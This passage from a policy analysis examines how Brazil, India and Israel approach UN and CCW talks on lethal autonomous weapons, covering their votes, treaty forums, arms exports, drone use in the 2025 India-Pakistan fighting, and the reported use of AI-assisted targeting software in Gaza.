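The remaining members agree on the goal but differ on how hard to push for it. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), a transcript from 7 September, records Panama's delegate complaining that some states were using consensus as a veto. The delegate favoured exploring the majority route under Article 8. Peru, whose ambassador was to chair the review conference's committee on autonomous weapons, spoke of building bridges between positions. Colombia wanted a mandate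 to negotiate within the convention. Cuba was among the most critical of the agreed elements and regretted that the group had deleted references to ethics.

Article 8 may be Brazil's best unused option. Calling a conference under it takes 65 of the convention's 128 parties. In August, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counted 66 that had declared they were ready to negotiate on the draft text. The route would also suit Brazil's stated preference, since it stays inside the convention and can begin without Russia's consent. But 66 is only one more than the required number, and some of those parties would probably refuse to force a conference on the United States and Russia. The conference would also still face the old dispute over voting. Brazil did not mention Article 8 in its 8 September statement.

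### Why Brazil wants a treaty

Brazilian diplomats usually present the position as following from Brazil's commitment to law. The 1988 constitution commits Brazil to non-intervention and the peaceful settlement of disputes, and it allows nuclear activity only for peaceful purposes. Brazil later opened its nuclear sites to joint inspection with Argentina. At the General Assembly's First Committee in 2025, Brazil said that "accountability for decisions involving life and death cannot be delegated to algorithms". It also expressed concern about the erosion of the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which several European states were leaving that year because they feared Russia.

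Brazil has been less willing to give up cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. More than a hundred states adopted a treaty banning them in 2008, and Brazil has never joined. A Brazilian company, Avibras, made cluster rockets, and Human Rights Watch found remnants of Brazilian ones in Yemen, where a Saudi-led coalition was fighting. Brazilian officials objected that the treaty's supporters had negotiated it outside the UN and had exempted some advanced munitions that rich countries were more likely to make. The second objection is reasonable, but the first is less convincing because governments also negotiated the landmine treaty outside the UN, and Brazil joined that one. An important difference is that Brazil had stopped exporting landmines years earlier, while it still had cluster munitions to sell. Brazil's respect for law is probably sincere, but at least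 once it has put its own manufacturers' interests first.

Safety from attack is another plausible motive, because it makes supporting a treaty easier. Brazil has not fought a war with a neighbour since 1870, and it does not need autonomous weapons to make up for a shortage of soldiers on a threatened border. Ukraine, Poland and the Baltic states are in the opposite position, and they abstained in New York in 2024. But governments under threat can support a treaty too. Finland and Norway both border Russia, and they signed Brazil's working paper, as did Pakistan. Brazil's own region is not entirely calm either. In December 2023 the army reinforced the northern border because Venezuela was pressing its claim to most of Guyana.

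Brazil's arms industry would lose little from a protocol. Embraer, its largest aerospace company, earns most of its revenue from civilian aircraft, and its best-known military products, a transport plane and a light attack aircraft, are both crewed. Drones are a smaller business. Embraer set up a drone joint venture in 2011 with the Brazilian subsidiary of Elbit, an Israeli arms company, and closed it in 2016. Brazil's air force has flown Israeli-made drones. Embraer later bought a stake in XMobots, a Brazilian drone maker, which in 2023 announced plans with the European missile company MBDA to arm one of its models. Brazil therefore has some commercial interest in armed drones, but those whose operators pick each target would remain legal under any protocol it has proposed. Brazil is not a significant exporter of weapons that select their own targets.

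Brazil also has a long-standing dislike of rules that powerful countries write for everyone else. It stayed out of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1998, partly because it thought the treaty unfair to states without nuclear weapons. It has not endorsed the American declaration on military AI, and as host of the 2025 BRICS summit it backed a statement calling for the UN to have a central role in governing AI. This dislike explains why Brazil wants to negotiate within the convention, where every member can object and no small group can write the rules alone, better than it explains why Brazil wants a treaty. But Brazil drafted the joint statement with Ireland, Norway and Switzerland, which are among the world's richest countries, and the consensus rule it defends lets the United States and Russia block the treaty it wants.

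### Advocacy that costs little

A sceptic could say that Brazil gains standing among developing countries and humanitarian groups by backing binding rules while giving up almost no military capability, since its armed forces don't depend on autonomous weapons and its companies barely sell them. The cluster munitions case supports this view, because Brazil found reasons to stay out of a ban that would have affected a Brazilian product.

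Brazil's 2025 paper cites the "broad and cross-regional call" for negotiations as evidence that the demand is widely shared. The coalition does include countries with much larger military industries than Brazil's, such as France and Germany, which have a good deal to lose from a badly written treaty. But the request they signed left open whether the rules would be legally binding, so their signatures do not show that states with more at stake want binding rules, as Brazil does.

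The other answer is that a protocol would largely restate duties that already bind armed forces, such as the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can limit. If that is right, Brazil is asking other governments to give up only weapons they could not lawfully use anyway. This argument is convincing for the prohibitions but weaker for the rest of the text. Under the requirements for testing, traceability and human control, a country with a large drone force would have to redesign some weapons or keep them at home, while Brazil would have little to change.

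Brazil would give up little under a treaty. It may still be right that one is needed, but its signature would bring few weapons under the rules. Singapore's delegate said in September that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities in these weapons did not join. Brazil's insistence on negotiating within the convention partly addresses that concern by keeping those states in the talks.

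Brazil's power to block is also of limited use to it, because the consensus rule helps governments that are content for nothing to happen much more than it helps a government that wants a treaty. In November Brazil accepted a mandate that NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes as allowing either binding or optional rules. This was more than the renewal of talks that Brazil had ruled out but less than the clear mandate to negotiate that it had asked for. The expert group's mandate had expired, so an objection from Brazil could have ended the Geneva talks altogether, which would have hurt Brazil more than Russia.

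Brazil could show more commitment by accepting legal limits or political risk than by signing another joint statement. It could pass a law that holds its own armed forces and arms exporters to the rules it wants in the protocol, including the deleted rules on reliability and traceability. Or it could submit a formal proposal under Article 8 and find out how many of the 66 parties would support it.

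## India: slow work by consensus, with the great powers in the room

India, like Brazil, wants to keep talks on autonomous weapons within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Brazil hopes they will produce a treaty that the military powers take seriously. India favors the convention because no treaty can be adopted there unless India and those powers agree.

### What India asked for in Geneva

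On 8 September 2026, in the same session as Brazil's delegate, India's ambassador called the newly agreed elements "a strong and carefully balanced foundation" and asked the review conference to endorse them, according to the United Nations transcript. The ambassador did not mention the final-week cuts that Brazil and others regretted. This does not prove that India asked for them, but India was evidently comfortable without the wording on reliability, predictability and traceability.

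The ambassador defended the convention as a forum because it brings together "major military powers alongside a wider membership". India has a practical reason to care which states take part, because China has larger and better-funded armed forces, and soldiers from the two countries killed one another on their disputed border in 2020. A treaty that bound India but not China would probably be worse for India than no treaty.

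India also argues that rules should balance "military necessity and humanitarian imperatives". Military necessity is the idea that armed forces may use the force needed to defeat an enemy, within the legal limits that protect civilians and wounded or captured soldiers. States had already put much the same phrase into the last of the expert group's eleven guiding principles, and India chaired the group in 2017 and 2018, when the group drafted most of them. India is therefore asking other governments to keep to wording it helped write.

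The ambassador warned against stigmatising emerging technologies and against rules that would impede legitimate research. *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, a brief from MP-IDSA, a research institute funded by India's defence ministry, makes this argument by comparing autonomous weapons with blinding lasers. The convention's protocol bans those lasers because they blind people, but armies may still use other lasers, for example to aim weapons. By analogy, states should judge an autonomous weapon by its effects and leave the underlying technology alone. The comparison is only partly convincing. Critics of autonomous weapons also worry about effects, but their main concern is that a machine chooses the target, and a rule about that has to deal with how the weapon works.

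India wants more time as well. The ambassador argued that the technology is changing quickly and that the group needs "sufficient time" to continue deliberating. Austria's delegate had also cited the pace of change that morning, but concluded that governments had no time left. Like the United States, India also proposed using the group to compare how governments apply the agreed elements and guiding principles at home. Such comparisons could be useful, since few governments publish how they test or approve autonomous weapons. But each government would choose what to disclose, and none would have to change anything.

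Finally, the ambassador asked states to avoid "parallel mandates or parallel set of rules". India could decline to join a breakaway treaty, but it still has reason to object to one. It imports many of its weapons and components, and the treaty might oblige suppliers in member states to stop selling it some of them. Other governments could also begin to treat the treaty's rules as the normal standard and India as falling short of it.

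The November decision gave India most of what it wanted, because the work stays in the convention and the legal force of any instrument remains undecided. It goes a little further than India had asked, since the experts must now develop an instrument and have only two years to do so.

### From no to yes at the General Assembly

India opposed the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and supported it in 2025, but the resolution changed more than India's position did.

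| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's vote in committee | No | Abstained | Yes |
| India's vote on the paragraph about applicable law | No | No | Abstained |
| Main request in the resolution | A report by the Secretary-General | Talks in New York open to every state | Completion of the elements in Geneva |

India explained its 2024 abstention in *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2024). It abstained on two paragraphs, saying that the expert group was already covering the subject and that parallel processes duplicated effort and resources. It voted against a third, objecting that the paragraph referred to "contentious concepts on which there is no agreement". It also opposed the paragraph on applicable law because it considered human rights law and international criminal law outside the First Committee's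 subject matter.

These objections also fit India's vote against the 2023 resolution, but they do not explain why India softened its position in 2024, when the text was worse for India on the question of forum because of the New York talks. India may have felt less need to oppose the Assembly outright after accepting the expert group's new mandate in Geneva in November 2023. It may also have wanted to avoid voting with Russia, Belarus and North Korea, the only states that voted no in 2024. In any case, India could register its objections in the votes on individual paragraphs.

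The change in 2025 is easier to explain, because the resolution sent the work back to the forum India preferred. In *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster* (2025), the Permanent Mission of India to the UN acknowledged the sponsors' efforts "to accommodate our concerns" and repeated, in almost the same words as the year before, that the convention was the appropriate forum. The sponsors won over a reluctant government with a resolution that left the next decision to the convention, where India has a veto.

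India objects to human rights law on substance as well as because of the committee's remit. Its delegation stated, in explaining its vote on a separate resolution on military AI, that India does not accept human rights obligations in armed conflicts (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *India’s Explanations of Vote (POST VOTING)*, 2025). But the International Court of Justice has held since 1996 that human rights protections continue to apply in war.

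The disagreement matters for autonomous weapons. The law of armed conflict lets soldiers attack enemy fighters at almost any time, unless they have surrendered or can no longer fight. Human rights law generally allows the authorities to kill someone only when necessary to protect life. A machine that selects people as targets might meet the first standard in some circumstances but could hardly ever meet the second. India uses its army against insurgents on its own territory, which may be part of the reason for its position.

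India's September 2026 statement largely repeated its 2024 arguments about the choice of forum and duplication of work. A further shift in its vote on the October 2026 resolution would therefore be weak evidence about its policy.

### Landmines and long borders

India takes a similar approach to landmines. It does not belong to the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which has about 160 members, and it abstained on the UN General Assembly's resolution supporting the treaty in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In the United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), the Indian delegate said that India supported "the vision of a world free of anti-personnel landmines". But he preferred an approach that respects the defence needs of states, "especially those with long borders", and said that effective and affordable alternatives would make it easier to eliminate mines.

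India, like China and Pakistan, has accepted the weapons convention's amended protocol on mines, which restricts mines without banning them. India says it has stopped making mines that detectors cannot find, made its existing ones detectable and suspended exports. It also attends meetings of the mine ban treaty as an observer. If India treats autonomous weapons the same way, it would probably accept a protocol that sets conditions on their use, provided its rivals did too. It would probably not join a ban negotiated outside the convention, but would attend the meetings as an observer.

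A strict ban on autonomous weapons could also create a problem for India's argument about alternatives to mines. One possible replacement for a minefield is a line of sensors connected to guns, and the ban could rule out the most automated versions. India could then face treaties against both its mines and some of their possible replacements.

### Two votes against 180

On 2 November 2026 India and Israel cast the only votes against a First Committee resolution on regional control of conventional arms, which Pakistan and Belarus had proposed. According to *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (The New Indian Express, 2026), 180 states voted in favour and none abstained.

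webindia123's *India, Israel vote against Pakistan-backed UN arms control resolution* (2026) describes the text. It holds that states should pursue arms control mainly with their neighbours, because most threats to peace since the Cold War have arisen between neighbours. It favours a balance of defence capabilities within each region and gives states with larger military capabilities a special responsibility, which in South Asia would fall on India. India also voted separately against a paragraph that took favourable note of arms control proposals for South Asia.

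The Indian diplomat Anmol Sher Bedi objected that the resolution assumed states' security concerns "politely stop at their regional borders". He did not name China, but the argument makes most sense with China in mind. A military balance limited to South Asia would compare India's forces with Pakistan's and leave out China's, although India has to plan for both. China also supplied about four-fifths of Pakistan's arms imports between 2020 and 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

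Bedi was also sarcastic about the resolution's request that the UN Disarmament Commission, where all UN members discuss disarmament, draft principles for regional agreements. The commission had already agreed texts on related subjects in 1993, 1999 and 2017, and he saw no reason for another round "unless the aim is to keep the UN disarmament machinery busy". The complaint was odd because India had just asked for more deliberation on autonomous weapons, which the expert group had been discussing for nine years.

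The vote does not show a new alignment with Israel. Mishra (2026), in *India, Israel vote against Pak-backed UN resolution*, reported that people familiar with the matter denied any coordination and said India had held the same position for nearly three decades. They also said New Delhi does not accept the notion of a conventional balance in South Asia. India had voted against an earlier version of the same text (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING)*, 2023).

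India has been less isolated on the details. Reaching Critical Will lists a 2024 committee vote of 179 to 1 on the whole resolution, but 51 states abstained on its second operative paragraph. In the 2023 version, that paragraph requested work on new principles for regional agreements.

India rejects regional limits because it sees security as global, and it wants to go slowly on global limits for autonomous weapons because the technology is still changing. Each argument is reasonable on its own, but together they mean India would accept few new limits soon.

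### China, Pakistan and the drones of May 2025

The MP-IDSA brief attributes much of India's caution to its neighbours. Pakistan has nuclear weapons, and China is building AI into its armed forces. The brief argues that India cannot accept a legal framework that favours more technologically advanced countries, including China. Even a rule that applied equally to everyone could favour them. A demanding test standard, for example, might let China keep its weapons while India could not yet build ones good enough to pass.

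India's experience of nuclear treaties strengthens this concern. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only states that tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers, and India first tested in 1974. India regards that treaty, like the later nuclear test ban, as unfair to states that developed nuclear weapons later. Indian officials could reasonably fear that an early treaty on autonomous weapons would again protect the states that had already built them.

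But India has given up weapons under a treaty before. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which applies the same prohibition to every member and sends inspectors to check, and finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2009. MP-IDSA suggests in a brief that India joined this treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention because they impose universal and verified bans, although the biological treaty has no inspection system. Inspectors would struggle to verify a ban on autonomous weapons, so by those criteria India would find one hard to accept.

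India also has recent experience with weapons of this kind. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and struck targets there on 7 May. Both countries used drones heavily in the next four days of fighting. India said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones over 36 places in one night. Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Indian Harops, Israeli-made drones that circle an area and then dive into a target. An operator can pick the target by camera, or the Harop can home in on a radar signal by itself. In that second mode it comes close to the expert group's description of a lethal autonomous weapon system, so India has a direct interest in the exact wording of any rule.

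Six months after the conflict, India supported the Assembly's resolution for the first time. The resolution placed no restrictions on such weapons, so the vote does not mean that India had become more willing to give them up.

India's arms industry gives it another reason to avoid strict rules. The government wants to raise defence production to 3 trillion rupees a year by 2029, and exports to 500 billion from about 236 billion ($2.8 billion) in the year to March 2025. Indian companies already make loitering munitions, drones that wait over an area before they attack, for the Indian army. But this motive is probably weaker than the military one. India was the world's second-largest arms importer between 2020 and 2024, according to the Stockholm institute, so a strict protocol would probably affect what it buys, including from Israel, more than what it sells.

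### Pakistan's case for a protocol

Pakistan wants the binding rules that India resists. In 2013 it became the first government to call for a ban on autonomous weapons. Its delegate told the 2023 committee meeting that the expert group should develop international rules "through a new protocol spelling out prohibitions and regulations". Pakistan voted for that year's resolution and for every paragraph in it, including those India opposed.

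The two governments also disagreed about the General Assembly's role. Pakistan's delegate welcomed the resolution as a way to hear from UN members outside the weapons convention. He said that other disarmament bodies "can and should concurrently play a complementary role" on the wider subject of military AI, as long as they avoided duplication. He thought the problem was large enough to need a response across the UN.

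Pakistan has an interest in limits on autonomous weapons because India spends more than eight times as much on its armed forces, and Pakistan would struggle to keep up in an expensive competition. It also risks little by asking for a protocol as long as India, Russia and the United States can block one. Its request would test its intentions only if India agreed to negotiate.

Pakistan reasons about landmines almost exactly as India does. Its delegate told the same meeting that mines were "an integral part of Pakistan's defence" because its long borders have no natural obstacles. Pakistan also abstained on the resolution supporting the cluster munitions treaty, because it does not support important arms control treaties made outside the UN. The two rivals agree about landmines, which both rely on, but disagree about a weapon that India can better afford. This suggests that their relative strength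 shapes their positions more than any general view of arms control does.

Pakistan's preference for the convention leaves one possible route to agreement. Neither India nor Pakistan would have to accept limits alone, because both would have to consent to any protocol adopted there, and each could wait for the other before joining it, as they could have done with the protocol on mines.

### Human accountability on national terms

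India took a more cooperative tone on military AI as a whole. On 15 June 2026, at informal UN exchanges in Geneva, Ambassador Charanjeet Singh said that responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", NDTV reported. He wanted human judgement and oversight "throughout the AI lifecycle". India co-sponsored the meeting, which the UN's disarmament office convened with the Netherlands and South Korea. Singh warned that the growing number of separate initiatives risked producing competing rulebooks. India probably made an exception for these talks because participants could exchange views but not write rules.

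India gives up little by insisting on human accountability, because the eleven guiding principles have included it since 2019. India takes a similar position on nuclear weapons. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, quotes Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri as saying in February 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". Yet two months earlier India had abstained on the Assembly's resolution calling for human control over nuclear command systems. Ballawar, who formerly worked with India's foreign ministry, attributes the abstention to a concern that the text did not fully reflect the security of nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This reading is sympathetic to India, but it fits the country's wider habit of accepting a principle while avoiding a text that others could use against it.

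Singh also asked for "equitable access" to AI for developing countries, as India had at the AI summit it hosted in February. In October, IANS's *India urges nations to prevent countries like Pakistan from acquiring weaponisable sensitive* (2026) reported that India had asked governments not to transfer sensitive technology with military uses to countries like Pakistan, which India accuses of links to terrorism. The two requests are hard to reconcile because Pakistan is also a developing country, and much of the technology has both civilian and military uses.

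Singh offered one concrete contribution, a framework for "trustworthy AI in defence" that India presented at a side event the same day. It covers reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy. India's defence research agency, which also develops weapons, wrote the framework, so it may amount largely to self-assessment. But it includes reliability, which the expert group deleted from its own text less than three months later.

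India could use its proposal for comparing national practice to show how an Indian weapon performs under the framework. Other governments would then learn whether the standard is strict, but China and Pakistan would also learn something about the weapon, so India will probably disclose very little.

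## Israel: existing law is enough

Israel, like India, wants governments to discuss autonomous weapons slowly and only in Geneva, but it makes a more precise legal case for this than India does. It argues that the law of armed conflict already covers every weapon and that new rules would mostly cause confusion. Israel also sells weapons that find their own targets and has used software to help choose targets in Gaza, so it has more at stake than most governments making legal arguments on the subject.

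### The legal argument

Israel made its fullest case in 2024, in its submission for a report that the General Assembly had requested from the UN Secretary-General. It wrote that existing law provides "a sufficient legal framework" for any future use of these weapons in armed conflict.

The argument depends on the difference between an unlawful weapon and an unlawful attack. Apart from weapons that specific treaties ban, the law prohibits a weapon entirely only if it is indiscriminate by nature or causes needless suffering. The legality of any other weapon depends on how a commander uses it. The target must be a military one, and the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. A drone that attacks any tank-sized vehicle might be lawful against an armoured column in an empty desert and unlawful over a highway full of refugees' lorries. Israel therefore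 thinks assessments of a weapon should consider where a commander means to use it and what people decide beforehand, as well as its capabilities.

This is a good argument against banning autonomy as such. It is weaker against rules on use, because a protocol can also account for the setting. The Red Cross, for example, has long proposed limits on the area, duration and types of target, which would apply differently in the desert and on the highway.

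Israel also objects to turning practical concepts such as control, predictability, reliability and foreseeability into legal rules. It points out that no rule of international law requires "human control" over a weapon, and it sees such control as one possible means of obeying the law. A frightened or exhausted soldier also controls a rifle, and only the lawfulness of the shot matters legally.

In *CCW GGE on Emerging Technologies*, a 2019 statement for Israel in Geneva, Maayan listed more precise targeting, less damage to civilians and their property, and lower risk to soldiers as possible advantages of autonomous weapons. Supporters also expect faster reactions and fewer human errors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist*. Maayan presented these benefits as possibilities that deserved more study, and the public evidence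 supports little more than that.

Maayan said that people would always be accountable for using autonomous weapons, which would only carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. Few governments would disagree, and the draft that the GGE on LAWS was using in December 2025 likewise states that the law imposes obligations on states and individuals, "not on machines".

Existing law is harder to apply when a weapon does something its commander could not foresee. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a commander whose drone unexpectedly hit an ambulance might not be guilty of any crime. The state could still be responsible, but victims would struggle to prove it without records of why the drone attacked. Requirements for predictability and traceability are meant to close this gap, and Israel opposes making predictability a legal rule. Israel could reply that commanders must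 already take precautions, and that launching a weapon they do not understand would break existing law. But in that case, a careful army would have to change little to follow a rule that spelled this out.

Israel has accepted a specific ban before. In 2000 it agreed to be bound by the protocol on blinding lasers, even though general law already prohibited needless suffering.

Israel's preferred safeguard is legal review, in which a government's own lawyers check a new weapon before its forces use it. Israel has not joined Additional Protocol I, the main treaty that requires such reviews, and governments rarely publish the results.

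The expert group's final text, with reliability, predictability and traceability removed, was close to what Israel had asked for in 2024. Israel therefore probably welcomed the cuts, though this does not show that it requested them. Israel had also resisted new vocabulary elsewhere. In 2022 it told the governments behind a declaration on explosive weapons in towns and cities that terms such as "civilian harm" were not legal terms and that the declaration had "no bearing on international law".

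### The right forum, with the result left open

Israel wants the subject to stay with the weapons convention because the convention's members take military needs into account and decide by consensus. It also does not want anyone to assume that the talks will lead to a treaty. On 8 September 2026 its delegate praised the agreed elements but stressed that the outcome "does not prejudge" their nature, according to the United Nations transcript.

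Israel used to argue that it was too early to go beyond existing law. In 2019 Maayan said the discussion concerned "weapons that do not yet exist", so only incremental progress was responsible. By then the state-owned Israel Aerospace Industries had been selling the Harpy for more than two decades. This drone searches an area for enemy radars and dives into one without an operator choosing which. Israel may not have counted it as a *lethal* autonomous weapon because its target is a machine, although the radar's crew could well die too. Israel still insists that the talks cover only "lethal" systems, which could leave some of its products outside the rules.

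Israel's record on military AI in general is less consistent. In a 2025 paper for the Secretary-General, it noted that it had voted for the Assembly's 2024 resolution on the subject and said it saw value in "inclusive multilateral discussions". That December it voted against the next resolution, which mainly arranged more discussion. It also voted against the resolutions on autonomous weapons and on AI in nuclear command. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, so it may not want to endorse rules for commanding them, but Britain and France, which acknowledge their nuclear weapons, also opposed the nuclear resolution.

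Israel drew less attention than the great powers at the November 2026 review conference. The Reuters report *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026), published on the opening day, named only those two countries in its headline. After the conference, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, listed Israel with them among the big arms producers that had opposed binding rules, which about 100 countries supported. Kommersant's *Россия, США и Израиль выступили против запрета «роботов-убийц»* (2026) reported that the three countries and several other governments considered the demands premature and excessive. Neither of these last two reports quotes an Israeli delegate. Israel clearly opposed a binding mandate, but Russia and the United States would have stopped one without its help.

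### Exports, interceptors and unfriendly majorities

Israel signed defence export contracts worth $19.2 billion in 2025, its fifth record year in a row, according to its Ministry of Defense's *All-Time Defense Export Record* (2026). The ministry says exports have quadrupled in a decade, but by the yearly figures in its *Israel Defense Exports Update* (2026), they rose to about 3.3 times the 2015 total of $5.8 billion. These totals are the values of signed contracts, which can take years to deliver.

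| Category or region | Share of 2025 contracts | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles, rockets and air defence | 29% | $5.6 billion |
| Drones | 4% | $0.8 billion |
| Buyers in Europe | 36% | $6.9 billion |
| Buyers in Asia and the Pacific | 32% | $6.2 billion |

Israel's Ministry of Defense gives no separate figure for loitering munitions such as the Harpy and its successor, the Harop, and could count them as either drones or missiles. Even if all the drone sales were loitering munitions, they would be a small part of the total. But shares vary a lot from year to year, and drones made up about a quarter of contracts in 2022. The ministry also promotes autonomy as a selling point. Its announcement for a trade fair in Singapore is titled *Air Defense Systems, Autonomous UAVs, and Counter-Drone Solutions* (2026).

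Exports matter to the Israeli army as well as to the companies. The ministry's director general, Amir Baram, said that the budget for building up the armed forces "relies heavily on these partnerships". The ministry has also eased export licensing, and one official expects $100 billion in exports over the next five years, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel projects $100 billion in defense exports over next five years*. That averages $20 billion a year, only slightly more than in 2025.

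Commercial interest is therefore a real motive, but a treaty would probably not threaten most of these sales. Sensors, radar and crewed aircraft make up large parts of the total, and Germany's expanded purchase of Arrow 3, which intercepts ballistic missiles, helped produce the 2025 record, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Amid Record-Breaking Defense Exports* (2026). *Israeli arms sales break record for 5th year in row* (Fabian, 2026) reports that European buyers have also kept ordering despite sanctions over the war in Gaza. Many of those buyers want international rules on autonomous weapons. If they accepted a protocol, Israeli companies would have to meet its requirements to keep selling them the weapons it covered, even if Israel did not join.

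Speed is a stronger military reason for keeping autonomy. People in the town of Sderot have about 15 seconds to reach shelter after a rocket launch from Gaza. In June 2025 Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles and about a thousand drones at Israel in twelve days. A crew can approve some interceptions, but realistically not every shot in a large attack. Israel's Trophy system, which protects tanks by shooting down incoming rockets and missiles, has to act faster than its crew can.

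Most proposals for a treaty would leave these defences legal, though. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, whereas interceptors target missiles. Negotiators could also exempt defensive systems explicitly, so Israel's need for fast air defence justifies drafting a definition carefully but is a weak reason to refuse a treaty altogether.

Israel also has reasons to distrust forums that decide by majority. On the day Israel cast its three votes on AI, the UN General Assembly voted 145 to 6 to reaffirm the importance of Israel joining the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to the UN, 177 states supported a resolution on preventing an arms race in space, and only Israel and the United States voted against it. In November 2024 the International Criminal Court, which is independent of the UN, issued an arrest warrant for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu over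 the war in Gaza. Any new binding rule on weapons would give investigators another standard to apply to Israeli officers.

The weapons convention is safer for Israel because Israel can object there, but only as long as decisions require consensus. Palestine is also a member, and on 7 September 2026 its delegate raised the idea of a dedicated conference on autonomous weapons under Article 8, according to the United Nations. Israel's delegate that day asked governments to address the "abuse of international law by terrorist organizations". Israel often accuses Hamas of hiding fighters and weapons among civilians. The complaint has some merit, since doing so violates international law, but an attacker still has its own legal duties.

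### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

The best-documented military use of AI in Israel's recent wars is software that suggested targets to the army, while people decided whether to attack them. This kind of decision support mostly falls outside the Geneva talks, which focus on autonomous weapons that would attack without waiting for a person's decision.

The main accounts come from +972 Magazine, run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. In November 2023 they described Habsora (the Gospel), a system that suggests buildings to bomb. In April 2024 they published the claims of six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that rated how likely individual men in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

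The officers said Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected fighters early in the war. They said some staff spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. They also said the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter and used another tool that alerted it when a marked man had gone home.

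The army rejected much of this. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts had to check independently that each target met the legal definition, and that officers weighed the expected civilian harm before each strike. It has been more open about the Gospel, saying on its website in November 2023 that the system helped it produce targets quickly.

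| Question | The officers' claims | The army's reply |
|---|---|---|
| What does Lavender do? | Rates people as likely fighters | Helps analysts compare intelligence sources |
| Who makes the decision? | Staff, often with a very brief check | Analysts and officers, after independent checks |
| How much civilian harm was acceptable? | Fixed limits for junior fighters | An assessment for each strike |

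The officers were anonymous, and no outsider has examined the targeting records, so nobody can confirm the 20 seconds or the error rate. The claim about civilian harm has better support. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each endangered up to 20 civilians. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed after that day's Hamas attack but said its forces had followed the law. The dispute over Lavender is partly about words, since a database that compares intelligence on thousands of people can also rank them, but the more important disagreement is about how carefully people checked the results.

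If the officers are right, software that needs human approval can do much the same harm as an autonomous weapon. A person who approves a name in 20 seconds has little chance of catching an error, and an army can approve far more strikes this way than if analysts built every case from scratch. But a protocol on autonomous weapons would probably not cover Lavender, because a person still ordered each strike. The Assembly's separate exchanges on military AI are a more natural place to discuss Lavender, and Israel voted against holding them.

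Israel argues in Geneva that human control is not a legal requirement, yet it responds to the investigations of its targeting by saying that people checked every target. Its 2025 paper on military AI recommended that staff take "appropriate care" and that senior officials oversee high-consequence uses. The army could help show whether it follows that advice by publishing how long analysts spend on each target and how often they reject the software's suggestions.

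### If Washington changed its mind

Israel's votes have only partly moved with American ones. In 2024 both governments supported the resolution on military AI, and in 2025 both opposed its successor. On autonomous weapons, Israel abstained when the United States voted yes, and voted no only when the United States did. Israel may have wanted to vote no all along and found it easier to do so alongside the United States. But the wording of the resolutions also changed, so a few votes can't establish why Israel's votes changed.

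Israel can stay out of arms treaties that the United States, its main ally, has joined. In 2009 the United States accepted the protocols on incendiary weapons and explosive remnants of war to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which Israel still has not. Israel also remains outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States helped write, and it signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 but never ratified it. It is less clear how Israel would respond to real pressure, because successive American governments did not push hard for it to join any of these.

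American pressure led Israel to change its arms export policy without a treaty. In the 1990s Israel sold China the Harpy, an autonomous weapon, and China later sent some of the drones back for work. The United States feared that they could threaten its forces in a war over Taiwan, and in 2005 it suspended some military cooperation with Israel, including on the F-35 fighter. Israel agreed to consult Washington on sensitive sales and created a new export control agency.

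Washington still has similar leverage. Boeing helped develop Arrow 3, so Israel needed American approval to sell it to Germany. The United States supplied about two-thirds of Israel's imports of major arms between 2020 and 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and it gives Israel $3.8 billion in military aid a year. But Israel's arms industry is now large, and in January 2026 Netanyahu said he wanted to phase out the aid within ten years.

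If the United States accepted binding rules, Israel would probably not block them in Geneva on its own. It could more easily let the protocol pass and decline to join. Washington could still make Israeli companies follow some of the rules by attaching conditions to joint projects and export approvals, though it would have less control over how the Israeli army used its own weapons. The current aid agreement runs out in 2028, the same year the convention's members are due to take up the experts' draft. There is no public sign that any American government has linked the aid agreement to the draft.

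## Türkiye and the Gulf states: drone makers and buyers with divided votes

Türkiye, like Israel, exports drones on a large scale and holds that existing law is enough to regulate autonomous weapons. Several of its best customers are Gulf monarchies. Yet five of the six Gulf monarchies voted for the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, while Türkiye and the sixth, Saudi Arabia, abstained.

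### Türkiye's conditions for joining the consensus

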